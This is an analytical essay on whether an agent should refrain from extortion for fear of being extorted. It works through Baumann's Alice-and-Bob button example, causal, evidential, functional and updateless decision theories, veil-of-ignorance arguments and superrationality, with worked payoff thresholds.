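# Should an Agent Refrain from Extortion for Fear of Being Extorted? Correlated Decisions and Role Uncertainty

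## The extortion game and the decision theories applied to it

Extortion is a threat to make someone worse off than they would otherwise have been unless they comply with a demand, where carrying out the threat would also hurt the extorter. Kidnapping for ransom and ransomware attacks are examples. Most reasons against extortion are moral or legal, and the self-interested ones usually come down to fear of revenge or the police. Fear of being extorted may be another. If an agent concludes that it should extort whenever it would benefit, other agents who reason the same way will presumably do so too, and some of them may have power over the first agent.

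The question comes up in research on s-risks, the risks of suffering on a very large scale, because carried-out threats are one way such suffering could come about. Tobias Baumann discusses the idea briefly near the end of *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay mostly about credibility, retaliation and the other conditions that make threats work. Judging the idea requires a model of extortion as a game and an account of how one agent's choice can be relevant to another's when neither affects the other.

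### The game

The game has two players, an extorter and a target. The extorter moves first and either does nothing, which leads to the default outcome, or makes a threat. If threatened, the target either pays, which ends the game, or refuses. If the target refuses, the extorter either carries out the threat or drops it.

Whether a game of this shape is extortion depends on its payoffs. The extorter must prefer being paid to every other outcome, since otherwise there is no point in threatening. Paying must leave the target worse off than the default, since otherwise the target would gladly agree without a threat. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than either dropping it or the default, so that the extorter's only motive for threatening is to make the target pay.

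These conditions describe a threat, but ordinary bargaining often meets them too, as when a seller threatens to walk away unless the buyer raises the offer. A threat becomes extortion when carrying it out would also leave the target worse off than the default. A buyer who loses the sale is back where he started, but a target whose extorter follows through is worse off than if they had never met. Stuart Armstrong's post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* also uses the default to distinguish extortion from "brinksmanship", the threat to wreck a deal unless the other side offers more. People often disagree about what the default is, but it is clear in the following example.

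### Alice, Bob and the button

In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 from him not to press it. Each of them values every dollar equally, so dollar amounts can stand in for utilities.

Baumann leaves out, for simplicity, any cost of making the threat in the first place, such as the time it takes to prepare. The calculations here add one, of $50, which Alice pays whether or not the threat succeeds. The $50 is not part of Baumann's example. With it, the four endings look like this:

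| Ending | Alice has | Bob has | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob pays | $10,950 | $9,000 | $19,950 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,450 | $0 | $9,450 |
| Bob refuses, Alice lets it drop | $9,950 | $10,000 | $19,950 |

The game meets all the conditions for extortion. Because making a threat has a small extra cost, even a successful threat reduces the players' combined wealth. In Baumann's version, a successful threat only transfers $1,000 from one player to the other.

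In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann proposes three ratios for judging whether a threat should work. The extorter's possible gain divided by her possible loss should be above 1, and in the original example it is 1,000 to 500, or 2. The target's loss from paying, divided by the additional amount he would lose if the threat were carried out, should be below 1, and here it is 1,000 to 9,000, or about 0.11. The harm to the target divided by the cost to the extorter should be above 1, and here it is 20. Adding the $50 lowers the first ratio to about 1.7 and the third to about 18, so Alice's threat still passes all three tests comfortably.

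The gain-to-loss ratio leads to a number that Baumann does not calculate but that the rest of the argument needs: how often must targets pay for extortion to be worth the trouble? Suppose that Alice always carries out a refused threat, and that Bob pays with probability *q*. If he pays, she ends up $950 ahead of the default. If he refuses, she ends up $550 behind it. Her expected gain from making the threat is

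950*q* − 550(1 − *q*) = 1,500*q* − 550,

which is positive only if

*q* > (50 + 500) / (1,000 + 500) ≈ 0.37.

So the threat pays if Bob gives in more than about 37% of the time. Without the $50, the break-even rate would be one third. In general it is 1 / (1 + *r*), where *r* is Baumann's gain-to-loss ratio, and it rises quickly as the threat becomes more expensive to carry out. Baumann also considers a button that costs Alice $5,000 to press. She would then need Bob to give in about 84% of the time to break even.

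Paying costs Bob $1,000, and refusing costs him $10,000 if Alice presses the button. If he considers only this threat, he should pay when he thinks she is more than 10% likely to press it.

The argument here depends heavily on the assumption that Alice always follows through. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing. If she considers only what she can still gain, she won't press it, and if Bob knows this, he will refuse. She therefore needs some way to commit herself to the threat, or a way of making decisions that doesn't reconsider the choice from scratch at every move.

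### Four ways to decide, tried against a copy

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory disagree about which facts an agent should treat as depending on its choice. The disagreement is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The players cannot communicate, but each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does.

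Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice cannot affect what the copy does in the other room. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, then cooperating is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and defecting is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so the agent defects whatever *p* is. The copy does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains this result by distinguishing an act's efficacy from its auspiciousness. Cooperating is a good sign that the copy will cooperate, but it does not cause the copy to cooperate. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) held that defecting is rational however alike the players are, and however certain they are of deciding alike, because each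 will be $1,000 better off than if she had cooperated. CDT is the standard theory among academic decision theorists, so an argument for restraint that fails under CDT is harder to defend.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If she cooperates, she learns that her copy has cooperated too and can expect $1,000,000, whereas if she defects she can expect only $1,000. So she cooperates. The match does not have to be perfect. If she expects the other player to choose as she does with probability *m*, cooperating is worth 1,000,000*m* and defecting is worth 1,000,000(1 − *m*) + 1,000, so cooperating is better when *m* exceeds 0.5005. Lewis calculated this threshold, though he rejected the evidential reasoning behind it. The standard objection to EDT is that it gives weight to every kind of correlation. Suppose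 a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The simplest form of EDT tells an agent to give up smoking, even though doing so would not protect her from cancer.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, tells an agent to choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The agent in the dilemma notices that her copy is reasoning as she is, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. She prefers that both cooperate, so she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two working calculators, which must give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. The lesion does no calculating, so an FDT agent goes on smoking.

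To weigh her options under FDT, the agent must imagine her decision procedure giving an output that it logically cannot give, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that choosing an act and choosing the output of a function are equivalent when there is only one relevant instance of the function. An extorter whose decision function has no other relevant instance therefore has no more reason for restraint under FDT than under CDT.

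*Updatelessness* is a separate property that concerns which beliefs an agent uses to evaluate its options. An updateless agent follows the policy (a rule assigning an action to each possible observation) that looked best from its prior beliefs, even after it has learned more. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate its benefit with a variant of the twin case. A CDT agent learns that somebody is about to copy it and have it play against the copy. Before the copying, rewriting itself would change how both players behave, so it would rewrite itself to cooperate. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it refuses, because it can no longer affect the copy. An agent that follows the policy it would have chosen at the start cooperates at either time without rewriting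 itself.

The difference between acts and policies matters more when the copies are in different positions. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent, one a guard and the other an inmate. An FDT agent who has seen that she is the guard asks what agents with her observations should do. An agent who chooses before learning her role can decide what both the guard and the inmate will do, and the best policy for the two roles may differ from what FDT recommends to each. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies, although the version they set out in detail chooses among acts. Extorter and target are also different positions, so it matters whether an agent chooses before or after learning which one it is in.

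Updatelessness may encourage restraint, but it also gives an extorter a reason to press the button. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of someone who threatens to beat up a thief. Under CDT she should let a small theft go, since revenge would leave her worse off and recover nothing. An updateless agent may carry out the threat, because being the kind of agent who does so deters most thieves, and she rarely has to act on it. The same reasoning could give Alice the commitment she lacks.

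### Correlation without contact

The link between the agent and her copy is an example of *logical correlation*, in which two agents' choices are correlated because both run the same or similar reasoning, not because one choice causes the other. It is also more than a statistical coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But the calculators' answers to the same sum are linked, because the same arithmetic determines both.

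Exact copies are rare, so how much the idea matters outside thought experiments depends on how well it applies to agents that are only partly alike. Dai's formulation already covers programs that are written differently but always give the same output, and programs that agree only on some inputs. *Notes on can you control the past* adds that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires the players to share a decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind. Two people who differ in most ways may still decide a narrow question by the same steps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a formal setting in which an agent that allows for the possibility that other agents share its subroutines can treat its own actions as information about theirs.

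For agents that are merely similar, however, FDT's recommendation can depend on how the theory is formulated. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that two realistic agents whose algorithms differ slightly do not cooperate under a version of FDT based on something like causal intervention, but do under a version based on conditional probabilities. The two versions may therefore also differ on whether an extorter should refrain when she expects others to reason only roughly as she does.

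In the extortion game, Alice decides whether to threaten Bob, and Bob decides whether to pay. Because these are different decisions, Alice's choice would not by itself reveal Bob's, even if he were her copy. A correlation with someone who faces the same decision as Alice could give her a reason not to threaten. Suppose Carol has a button that would destroy Alice's money. If Carol reasons as Alice does, Alice's decision to threaten Bob is correlated with Carol's decision to threaten Alice. A CDT agent in Alice's place ignores this correlation because her choice has no effect on Carol's. An EDT agent counts it against threatening, since threatening Bob is evidence that Carol will threaten her. An FDT agent counts it to the extent that she and Carol run the same decision procedure.

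This is different from reputation. A threat shows other people what the extorter is like. They may then refuse to trade with her, but they may also fear her, which can help her. A target who pays shows others that he is worth threatening. Baumann discusses these as signaling effects, and they are causal because somebody has to learn what happened and act on it.

Retaliation is also a causal effect, so a CDT agent can take full account of it, and it can make a large difference. Baumann gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. With the $50 added, her break-even rate rises from about 37% to (50 + 2,500) / (1,000 + 2,500), or about 73%.

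Isolating the effect of logical correlation requires removing these other deterrents. Suppose Alice makes her threat in secret, Bob has no button, and nobody else ever learns of the threat. Alice then has no reason to fear retaliation or damage to her reputation, but if Carol reasons as Alice does, their decisions are still correlated.

There are four main positions on whether an agent should refrain from extortion. The first concerns role uncertainty, and holds that an updateless agent that chooses its policy before knowing whether it will be extorter or target should choose never to extort, provided that enough others choose as it does. The second is that an agent that already knows it is the stronger party should also hold back, because its decision to extort makes it more likely that stronger agents will extort it. A rival view relies on the target to prevent extortion, since an extorter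 who can predict a refusal has nothing to gain from threatening. On this view, agents should settle how they will answer threats before they worry about making them. Finally, some hold that extortion can be rational for an agent with the power to hurt others and good reason to expect payment. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* argues that extortion is a much more powerful tool than the threat to walk away from a deal.

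## The argument for never extorting when you do not know which role you will have

Baumann sketches the argument in a few sentences of *Factors of extortion scenarios*. An agent might refrain from extortion because people who reason as she does might extort her. She may lose that reason once she is confident that she will only ever be the one making threats. An updateless agent may still keep it, because she follows the policy that looked best before she knew anything about her position. At that point she was as likely to be threatened as to threaten, and the policy that looked best may have been never to extort. Baumann says only that this "potentially" follows, provided her decisions are strongly enough correlated with other people's. His essay contains no figures, and the calculations here are new ones that apply his reasoning to Alice and Bob and include the $50 cost of making a threat.

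### One policy for both roles

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether Alice or Bob gets the button. Before the toss, each chooses a policy that settles whether to threaten as extorter and how to answer as target. They run the same decision procedure on the same information, so Bob's policy will be whatever Alice's is. Neither cares what happens to the other. These are the policies that matter, with gains and losses measured from the default:

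| Policy that both follow | As extorter | As target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never threaten | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Threaten, and pay if threatened | +$950 | −$1,000 | −$25 |
| Threaten but never press the button, and refuse if threatened | −$50 | $0 | −$25 |
| Threaten and press the button if refused, and refuse if threatened | −$550 | −$10,000 | −$5,275 |

The second average is ½ × 950 − ½ × 1,000 = −25, and the last is ½ × (−550) + ½ × (−10,000) = −5,275, so never threatening has the highest average.

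At even odds, Alice is equally likely to end up with either player's result, so her expected gain or loss is half the change in their combined wealth. The $1,000 that a target pays goes to the extorter, so it cancels and can't raise her expectation. Only the $50 spent on making the threat remains, so she loses $25 on average. If the target refuses and the extorter presses the button, the two of them lose $10,550 between them, and Alice's expected loss is $5,275.

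The first row doesn't determine how a target should answer a threat, because neither player makes one when both follow that row's policy. Paying and refusing lead to different outcomes only when an agent meets an extorter who does not share her policy.

Restraint is better by only $25 on average. If threats cost nothing to make, as in Baumann's version, the −$25 in the second row becomes zero, and Alice has no reason to prefer restraint to everyone extorting and everyone paying. But the second row also assumes that every threat succeeds, and even a low failure rate matters more than the cost of making threats. Suppose that 1% of threats fail, perhaps because the target does not believe the extorter or cannot raise the money, and that the extorter then presses the button. The average loss rises from $25 to 0.99 × 25 + 0.01 × 5,275 = $77.50. If 10% fail, it is $550.

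### Why the shared policy matters

Not knowing her role does not by itself give Alice a reason to refrain from extortion. If she treats Bob's policy as fixed and he would pay, threatening when she can leaves her $475 better off on average, whether or not he would threaten her. If he would never threaten, she averages $475 by threatening and $0 by refraining. If he would threaten, she averages −$25 by threatening and −$500 by refraining.

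This has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. A CDT agent who expects targets to pay chooses to extort even before she knows her role. EDT and FDT agents refrain because they get $0 if they refrain and −$25 if they extort. The comparison changes if the match between the agents is less than perfect, and how close it has to be is a separate question.

A causal theory can also support restraint. Barnett's philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends "policy-based causal decision theory", in which an agent considers what her policy causes, not just what her act causes. Barnett identifies the policy with the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure, which for a computer program would be its original source code. Everything that code causes, including the behavior of other agents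 built from it, counts as an effect of her choice.

Two examples in the thesis show where this matters. In one, a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the board is both agents' policy, so choosing the policy determines what both do. In the other, the professor only asks the students to design an agent using their favorite decision theory, and they happen to arrive at the same algorithm. Each agent's policy then comes from its own designer, and neither policy causes the other.

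Under the theory, Alice should refrain from extortion if she and Bob both come from the algorithm on the whiteboard. If they are alike only by coincidence, she should treat his policy as fixed and take the extra $475. Someone who rejects logical correlation can therefore still accept the argument for agents with a common origin, such as copies of one program, but not for strangers who merely think alike.

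### When the odds are not even

Let *p* be the chance of being the extorter, *G* what a payment is worth to the extorter, *L* what it costs the target, and *s* the cost of making the threat. If everyone threatens and everyone pays, an agent can expect

*p*(*G* − *s*) − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Never threatening gives her zero, so extorting is better only if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G* − *s*).

If *G* and *L* are each $1,000 and *s* is $50, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,950, or about 0.513. An agent with a 60% chance of being the extorter gains $170 on average by extorting, and one with a 90% chance gains $755.

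So the argument supports restraint only for agents who are at least about as likely to be targets as extorters. An updateless agent who expected from the start to be the extorter would choose a policy of extortion and stick to it. Baumann makes a similar point about measures that would make threats less feasible for everyone. He argues that agents on average have an interest in such measures because extortion destroys value, but that this may change for an agent who becomes confident that she will make threats but never face them. The argument therefore depends heavily on *p*, and on whether an agent may use what she knows about her own power when she sets it.

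The formula also assumes that both sides follow the same policy, which is harder to believe when the odds are uneven. If Alice has a 60% chance of getting the button and Bob has a 40% chance, a policy that earns her an average of $170 costs him an average of $220. They may use the same procedure and still choose differently because they put different odds into it.

Not everyone can be above the threshold at once, since every threat has a target as well as an extorter. The policy of extorting still loses money on average when one extorter has many targets, as in ransomware. Suppose that one agent in ten will be able to threaten the other nine. Each agent has a 10% chance of being the extorter, who collects nine times, for a total gain of $8,550. The average is 0.1 × 8,550 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −$45. The payments cancel again, leaving the $450 cost of nine threats, shared among ten agents.

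Paying often costs the target more than the extorter gains. For example, a family might have to sell its house in a hurry to raise a ransom. If it costs a target $2,000 to deliver $1,000, the policy of threatening and paying averages −$525 at even odds, and the threshold rises to 0.68. Failed threats also raise the threshold. In the original example, a 1% failure rate raises it from 0.513 to about 0.54, and a 10% failure rate to about 0.70.

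Extorting can also average a gain. Suppose Alice would demand an object that is worth $1,000 to whoever is the extorter but only $500 to the target. With even odds of having either role, extorting averages a gain of $225, so it is better than doing nothing. But the extorter could buy the object instead. At a price of $750, both sides would gain $250 and nobody would spend $50 on a threat. When the object is worth more to the extorter than to the target, the updateless agent should prefer trade, and extortion is attractive only if trade is impossible.

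### Risk aversion

So far a dollar has been worth the same to an agent however many she has. For most people an extra dollar matters less the richer they are, and a simple way to model this is to let utility be the square root of wealth. Never threatening then gives Alice √10,000 = 100. Threatening and paying gives her

½√10,950 + ½√9,000 ≈ 99.76.

For her this is as bad as losing $49 for certain, about twice the loss to an agent who doesn't mind risk. Risk aversion also breaks the tie that arises when threats are free and always succeed. Extortion then replaces a certain $10,000 with a gamble that has the same average. The gamble is worth ½√11,000 + ½√9,000 ≈ 99.87 to her, which is less than the 100 she gets from keeping the $10,000.

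With a demand of $1,000, a tenth of each player's wealth, risk aversion raises the threshold only slightly, from 0.513 to 0.525. Suppose instead that the extorter demands $9,000, which a target would still rather pay than lose everything. An agent who is indifferent to risk still loses $25 on average, and her threshold falls to about 0.501 because the $50 is tiny compared with the payment. For the square-root agent, the policy is worth only 84.6, which is as bad as a certain loss of more than $2,800. She would choose to extort only if her chance of being the extorter were above 0.64. So when the stakes are high, risk aversion gives an agent a much stronger reason for restraint than the cost of threats does.

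Baumann also suggests that risk aversion might deter threats in high-stakes conflicts, because both sides can lose a lot. In that case, the extorter is afraid of how a particular threat will turn out. Alice, who does not yet know the result of the coin toss, would prefer restraint even if she were sure that every threat would succeed, because she might be the one who pays.

### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's

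Choosing without knowing one's position is an old idea in moral philosophy. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi independently proposed comparing income distributions as someone would if she knew the incomes but not which would be hers, and had an equal chance of each. If she follows the standard axioms of expected utility, she will rank the distributions by their average utility. Alice makes the same kind of comparison between $0 and −$25.

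Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, explains that Vickrey and Harsanyi differ on what the observer does not know. Vickrey's observer keeps her own preferences, like an immigrant choosing between countries without knowing what she will earn in each. Harsanyi's observer must also take on the tastes of whoever she turns out to be, so she has to judge whether it is better to be a rich person with expensive tastes or a poor person with modest ones. Harsanyi thought that all observers with enough psychological knowledge would agree about such comparisons. Mongin doubts this and points out that a banker might prefer to be a poor and lighthearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would prefer to be rich and worried.

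The updateless agent is closer to Vickrey's observer. Alice keeps her own goals and imagines that somebody else holds the button. She compares the $950 she might gain with the $1,000 she might lose, both by her own standards, so the argument does not require comparing her utility with Bob's.

Mongin objects that an observer who keeps her own preferences is not impartial enough to make a moral judgment. That is a problem for a theory of justice, but not for Alice, who is only asking what serves her goals. He also objects that Vickrey's theorem gives a single ranking only if everyone has the same preferences, including the same attitude to risk. This does apply to Alice, because people's attitudes to risk vary. Suppose two agents each have a 52% chance of being the extorter. If one is indifferent to risk and the other has the square-root utility function, the first will extort and the second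 will refrain, although both reasoned the same way. So Alice can expect Bob to choose as she does only if their attitudes to risk are also similar.

John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), hides much more. The people choosing principles of justice do not know their intelligence or strength, or even their own conceptions of the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls this a "thick" veil and contrasts it with the "thin" one in Harsanyi's theory, behind which the chooser knows everybody's desires and circumstances but not who she is. In John Locke's version of the social contract, the parties know how rich and powerful they are, and Rawls thought that the strong could use their "threat advantage" to extract better terms from the weak. He chose a thick veil partly to prevent this and make the agreement fair. The updateless agent does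 not aim at fairness, and ignores her strength only because her prior beliefs did not include it.

Rawls also proposed a different rule for choosing, "maximin", which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of the policy of never threatening is keeping $10,000, and the worst outcome of threatening and paying is being left with $9,000. An agent who follows maximin therefore has no threshold and refrains if there is any chance that she will be the target. But as Gustafsson and Mogensen point out in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (2025), Rawls offered maximin only as a rule of thumb for particular conditions. One condition is that the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum she can be sure of. Alice does not meet this condition, because she values every dollar equally.

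The philosopher Lara Buchak holds a view between these two, on which people behind the veil give extra weight to the worse outcomes. If Alice gave the better outcome a weight of a quarter rather than a half, she would value the policy of threatening and paying at 9,000 + ¼ × 1,950 = $9,487.50, which is less than the $10,000 she gets from restraint. Gustafsson and Mogensen do not adopt this approach, partly because it has well-known difficulties when choices are made in sequence, as they are in an extortion game.

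### Where the even odds come from

Alice's even odds come from a coin toss, but most agents' roles are not decided that way. Harsanyi derived equal chances from complete ignorance using the "principle of insufficient reason", which treats possibilities as equally likely when one knows nothing that favors any of them. Mongin argues that this step is easy to attack. He considers letting each observer have her own probabilities instead, which may lead observers to different conclusions. In the case of extortion, some agents' prior beliefs would then put them above the threshold and others' would not. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman also rejects a version of Harsanyi's assumption on which Buchak's view depends.

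Counting extorters and targets gives better support for Baumann's claim that the agent was originally as likely to threaten as to be threatened. If each threat involves one extorter and one target, an agent with no information about which she will be can reasonably estimate her chance of either role at one half. But it is a strong assumption that any real agent ever had no such information.

The odds become harder to define when the number of people depends on chance. Gustafsson and Mogensen discuss a choice in which saving gives the first generation a well-being of 1 and creates a 50% chance that a second generation will exist, with a well-being of 13. Not saving gives the first generation 5. Saving is worth 7, 5 or 4, depending on how one calculates the chance of belonging to each generation, so it can be better than, as good as or worse than not saving. They defend the method that gives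 4, which first settles the chance events and then treats a person as equally likely to be anyone who exists in the resulting outcome.

This ambiguity matters little for extortion. Suppose an extorter is equally likely to have one target or nine. Under the method Gustafsson and Mogensen defend, an agent has a 30% chance of being the extorter, and the policy of threatening and paying costs her $35 on average. If she instead treats all twelve possible positions as equally likely, her chance of being the extorter is about 17% and the average cost is about $42. She should refrain under either method, because threats reduce the group's total wealth however many targets there are.

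### What philosophers say about choosing behind a veil

Gustafsson and Mogensen write about justice between generations, not extortion, but their main proposal is close to what the argument for restraint depends on. Theories like Rawls's usually assume that the parties' agreement causes certain principles to govern their society. This makes it hard to explain why the parties would agree to save for the future if they know that they all belong to one generation and each wants only to be as well off as possible. Their ancestors have either saved or not, and nothing the parties do can change that.

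The paper's answer is that the parties should treat their choice as evidence of which principles govern society, not as a cause of them. Choosing a principle that requires saving is then good news because it indicates that earlier generations saved too. Self-interested parties who follow EDT will therefore choose to save. Parties who follow CDT would have no preference among the principles, since they would not expect their choice to affect anything. Similarly, when Alice chooses restraint before the toss, she learns that Bob has chosen it too, though she did not cause his choice.

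However, Gustafsson and Mogensen link the parties to other generations by assuming that everyone, past, present and future, complies with whatever principles the parties choose. They assume this because they are describing ideal justice. Alice cannot assume that everyone will comply with her policy, so she needs some reason to believe that the people who might have power over her will choose as she does.

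The remaining difficulty is what Alice should do after the toss, when she can see that she has the button. Baumann compares her situation to a problem called "counterfactual mugging", which Barnett discusses under the name "the Curious Benefactor". A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $5. If it lands heads, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid the $5 after tails. It lands tails, and he asks for the money. Under both CDT and EDT, you should keep it, because you can no longer win the $1,000,000. Before the toss, though, the expected value of a policy of paying was ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,997.50, compared with $0 for refusing. Under Barnett's theory, you should pay, because the theory does not take into account what the agent has observed since her policy was fixed.

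One objection is that people could exploit such an agent. The psychologist might keep tossing until he got tails and only then mention the game. Barnett replies that this would be a different problem, since the agent would never have had a real chance at the million, and that the theory would tell her to refuse. Similarly, if Alice was never at risk of being extorted, the argument gives her no reason to refrain from extortion.

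Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in the case of the Curious Benefactor, and defends the theory with a different example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver has broken down in the desert at midnight, and the only other person around will rescue her if she promises to pay a large reward once they get home. She cannot lie convincingly. If she would refuse to pay once home because paying no longer benefits her, the stranger will see this and leave her there. An agent who ignores the fact that she is already safe will pay, so she can promise honestly and be rescued.

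This supports sticking to a policy, but it gives less support to refraining from extortion. The driver who pays is alive because she is the kind of person who pays. If Alice has the button and does not use it, she gives up $950, and her policy would have saved her $1,000 only if the toss had come out the other way. Her position is much more like that of the person who has just seen the coin land tails, but the stakes favor the policy less. The Curious Benefactor asks for $5 in return for an equal chance at $1,000,000, whereas Alice gives up $950 in one role to save $1,000 in the other.

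## The argument for not extorting when you know you are the stronger

Suppose Alice does take into account that she has the button. She is stronger than Bob, but Carol, who also has a button, is stronger than Alice. If Alice and Carol reason alike, Alice's threatening Bob is evidence that Carol will threaten Alice, and that may be a reason for Alice not to threaten him. Unlike the argument from role uncertainty, this argument does not require Alice to follow a policy she would have chosen before the toss.

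### How strong the evidence must be

Let *D* be how much more likely a stronger agent is to extort Alice if she extorts than if she refrains. If the probability of her being extorted is 0.7 when she extorts and 0.3 when she refrains, *D* is 0.4. EDT and FDT agents can give *D* a positive value, but a CDT agent sets it to zero.

Let *N* be the number of encounters in which Alice could be the target. As before, *G* is what a payment is worth to the extorter, *L* is what it costs the target, *s* is the cost of making the threat, and targets always pay. By threatening Bob, Alice gains *G* − *s*. She should also expect *N* × *D* more threats against herself, each of which costs her *L*. So restraint is better if

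*NDL* > *G* − *s*.

This condition and the figures derived from it are new calculations. If the payment is $1,000 and making a threat costs $50, *D* must exceed 0.95 when there is one encounter with a stronger agent, but only 0.095 when there are ten. If targets lose $2,000 for every $1,000 that extorters gain, *D* must exceed 0.475 when there is one encounter.

Failed threats also make restraint easier to justify, because they cost targets far more than they cost extorters. If 1% of threats fail and the extorter then presses the button, a threat brings in $935 on average and costs the target $1,090, so the *D* required for one encounter falls to 0.86. If 10% fail, it falls to 0.42.

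Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, derives a similar condition for cooperation in general. Two similar agents each choose between giving the other a reward, *b*<sub>other</sub>, and keeping a smaller one, *b*<sub>u</sub>. Under EDT an agent should give if

*b*<sub>other</sub> > *b*<sub>u</sub> / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)),

where P(C|C) is the probability that the other agent cooperates if she does, and P(C|D) is the probability that the other cooperates if she defects. The denominator plays the part of *D* in the extortion game. If each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the reward she gives must be at least five thirds of the reward she gives up.

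At that level of similarity, Alice should spare Bob only if being extorted herself would cost her more than about $1,583. If she would lose $1,000, her decision and Carol's would have to match 97.5% of the time. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, matching 50.05% of the time was enough, because the other player's cooperation was worth a thousand times what an agent gained by defecting. In the extortion game, being spared is worth $1,000 and extorting is worth $950. The evidential argument therefore requires strong correlation when a threat merely moves money from one person to another, and much weaker correlation when extortion is wasteful or there are many stronger agents.

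*D* also depends on what Alice already knows. Oesterheld imagines a game in which 20 similar people must each decide by post whether to cooperate. A postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the answers tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She can now infer almost nothing about their choices from her own, so she has no evidential reason to cooperate. Alice is in much the same position if she has watched Carol extort people for years. The argument works best for an agent who knows that she is stronger than her target but knows little about how those above her behave.

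### Hofstadter, Drescher and Oesterheld

The reasoning goes back to at least the 1970s, but it got its name from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about it in *Scientific American* in 1983. Hofstadter sent a letter to 20 friends and colleagues asking each to cooperate or defect without consulting the others. In a simplified version that Oesterheld uses, a player who cooperates gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who defects gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting than by cooperating. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

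Hofstadter thought that rational players should cooperate. They all have the same information, so if one of them reasons to an answer, the rest will reach it too, just as schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 all get the same number. Hofstadter called this "superrationality". The "super" means that the reasoning takes in the whole group, as in "superorganism", not that the players are unusually rational.

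In the terms used for extortion, Hofstadter assumed that *D* is 1, but a much lower value is enough. With 19 other players and $2 at stake with each, cooperating is better whenever *D* is above 5/38, or about 0.13. Hofstadter's friends were mostly unconvinced, and 14 of the 20 defected. Some of the six who cooperated had other reasons, and one did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

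Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) takes the idea further, calling it "subjunctive reciprocity" and arguing that it gives even a selfish person reason to treat others well, including people who can do nothing in return. Drescher sees this as the basis of morality and a way of deriving "ought" from "is", and thinks people already take such considerations into account without having a theory of them.

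Oesterheld draws heavily on Drescher's analysis but disagrees with him about morality. Superrationality tells an agent how to get what she already wants, so it starts from an "ought". An egoist in sixteenth-century Spain might have found it prudent to behave like a devout Catholic, but that would not have been a discovery about ethics. Likewise, if the argument against extortion works, it gives Alice a financial reason to spare Bob rather than a moral one.

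The two also disagree about how much superrationality matters in everyday life. Drescher applies it to ordinary dealings between people. Oesterheld thinks it rarely matters there, because people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide, and because repeated dealings already give them causal reasons to cooperate. Oesterheld instead applies it to a universe so large that most of its inhabitants can never meet. Oesterheld argues that an agent in such a universe should do more for the values of distant agents, because others who reason similarly will then probably do more for its values. This idea, which Oesterheld called "multiverse-wide superrationality", is now better known as *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL).

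The paper does not discuss extortion, threats or coercion as a topic. It comes closest in three places. In the introduction, Oesterheld writes that if we "relinquish opportunities to exploit" other value systems, similar agents will probably do the same. One of his rules of thumb is to avoid hurting other widely held value systems for a comparatively small gain. He also uses a thought experiment to consider whether a powerful civilization should destroy a weaker one for its resources.

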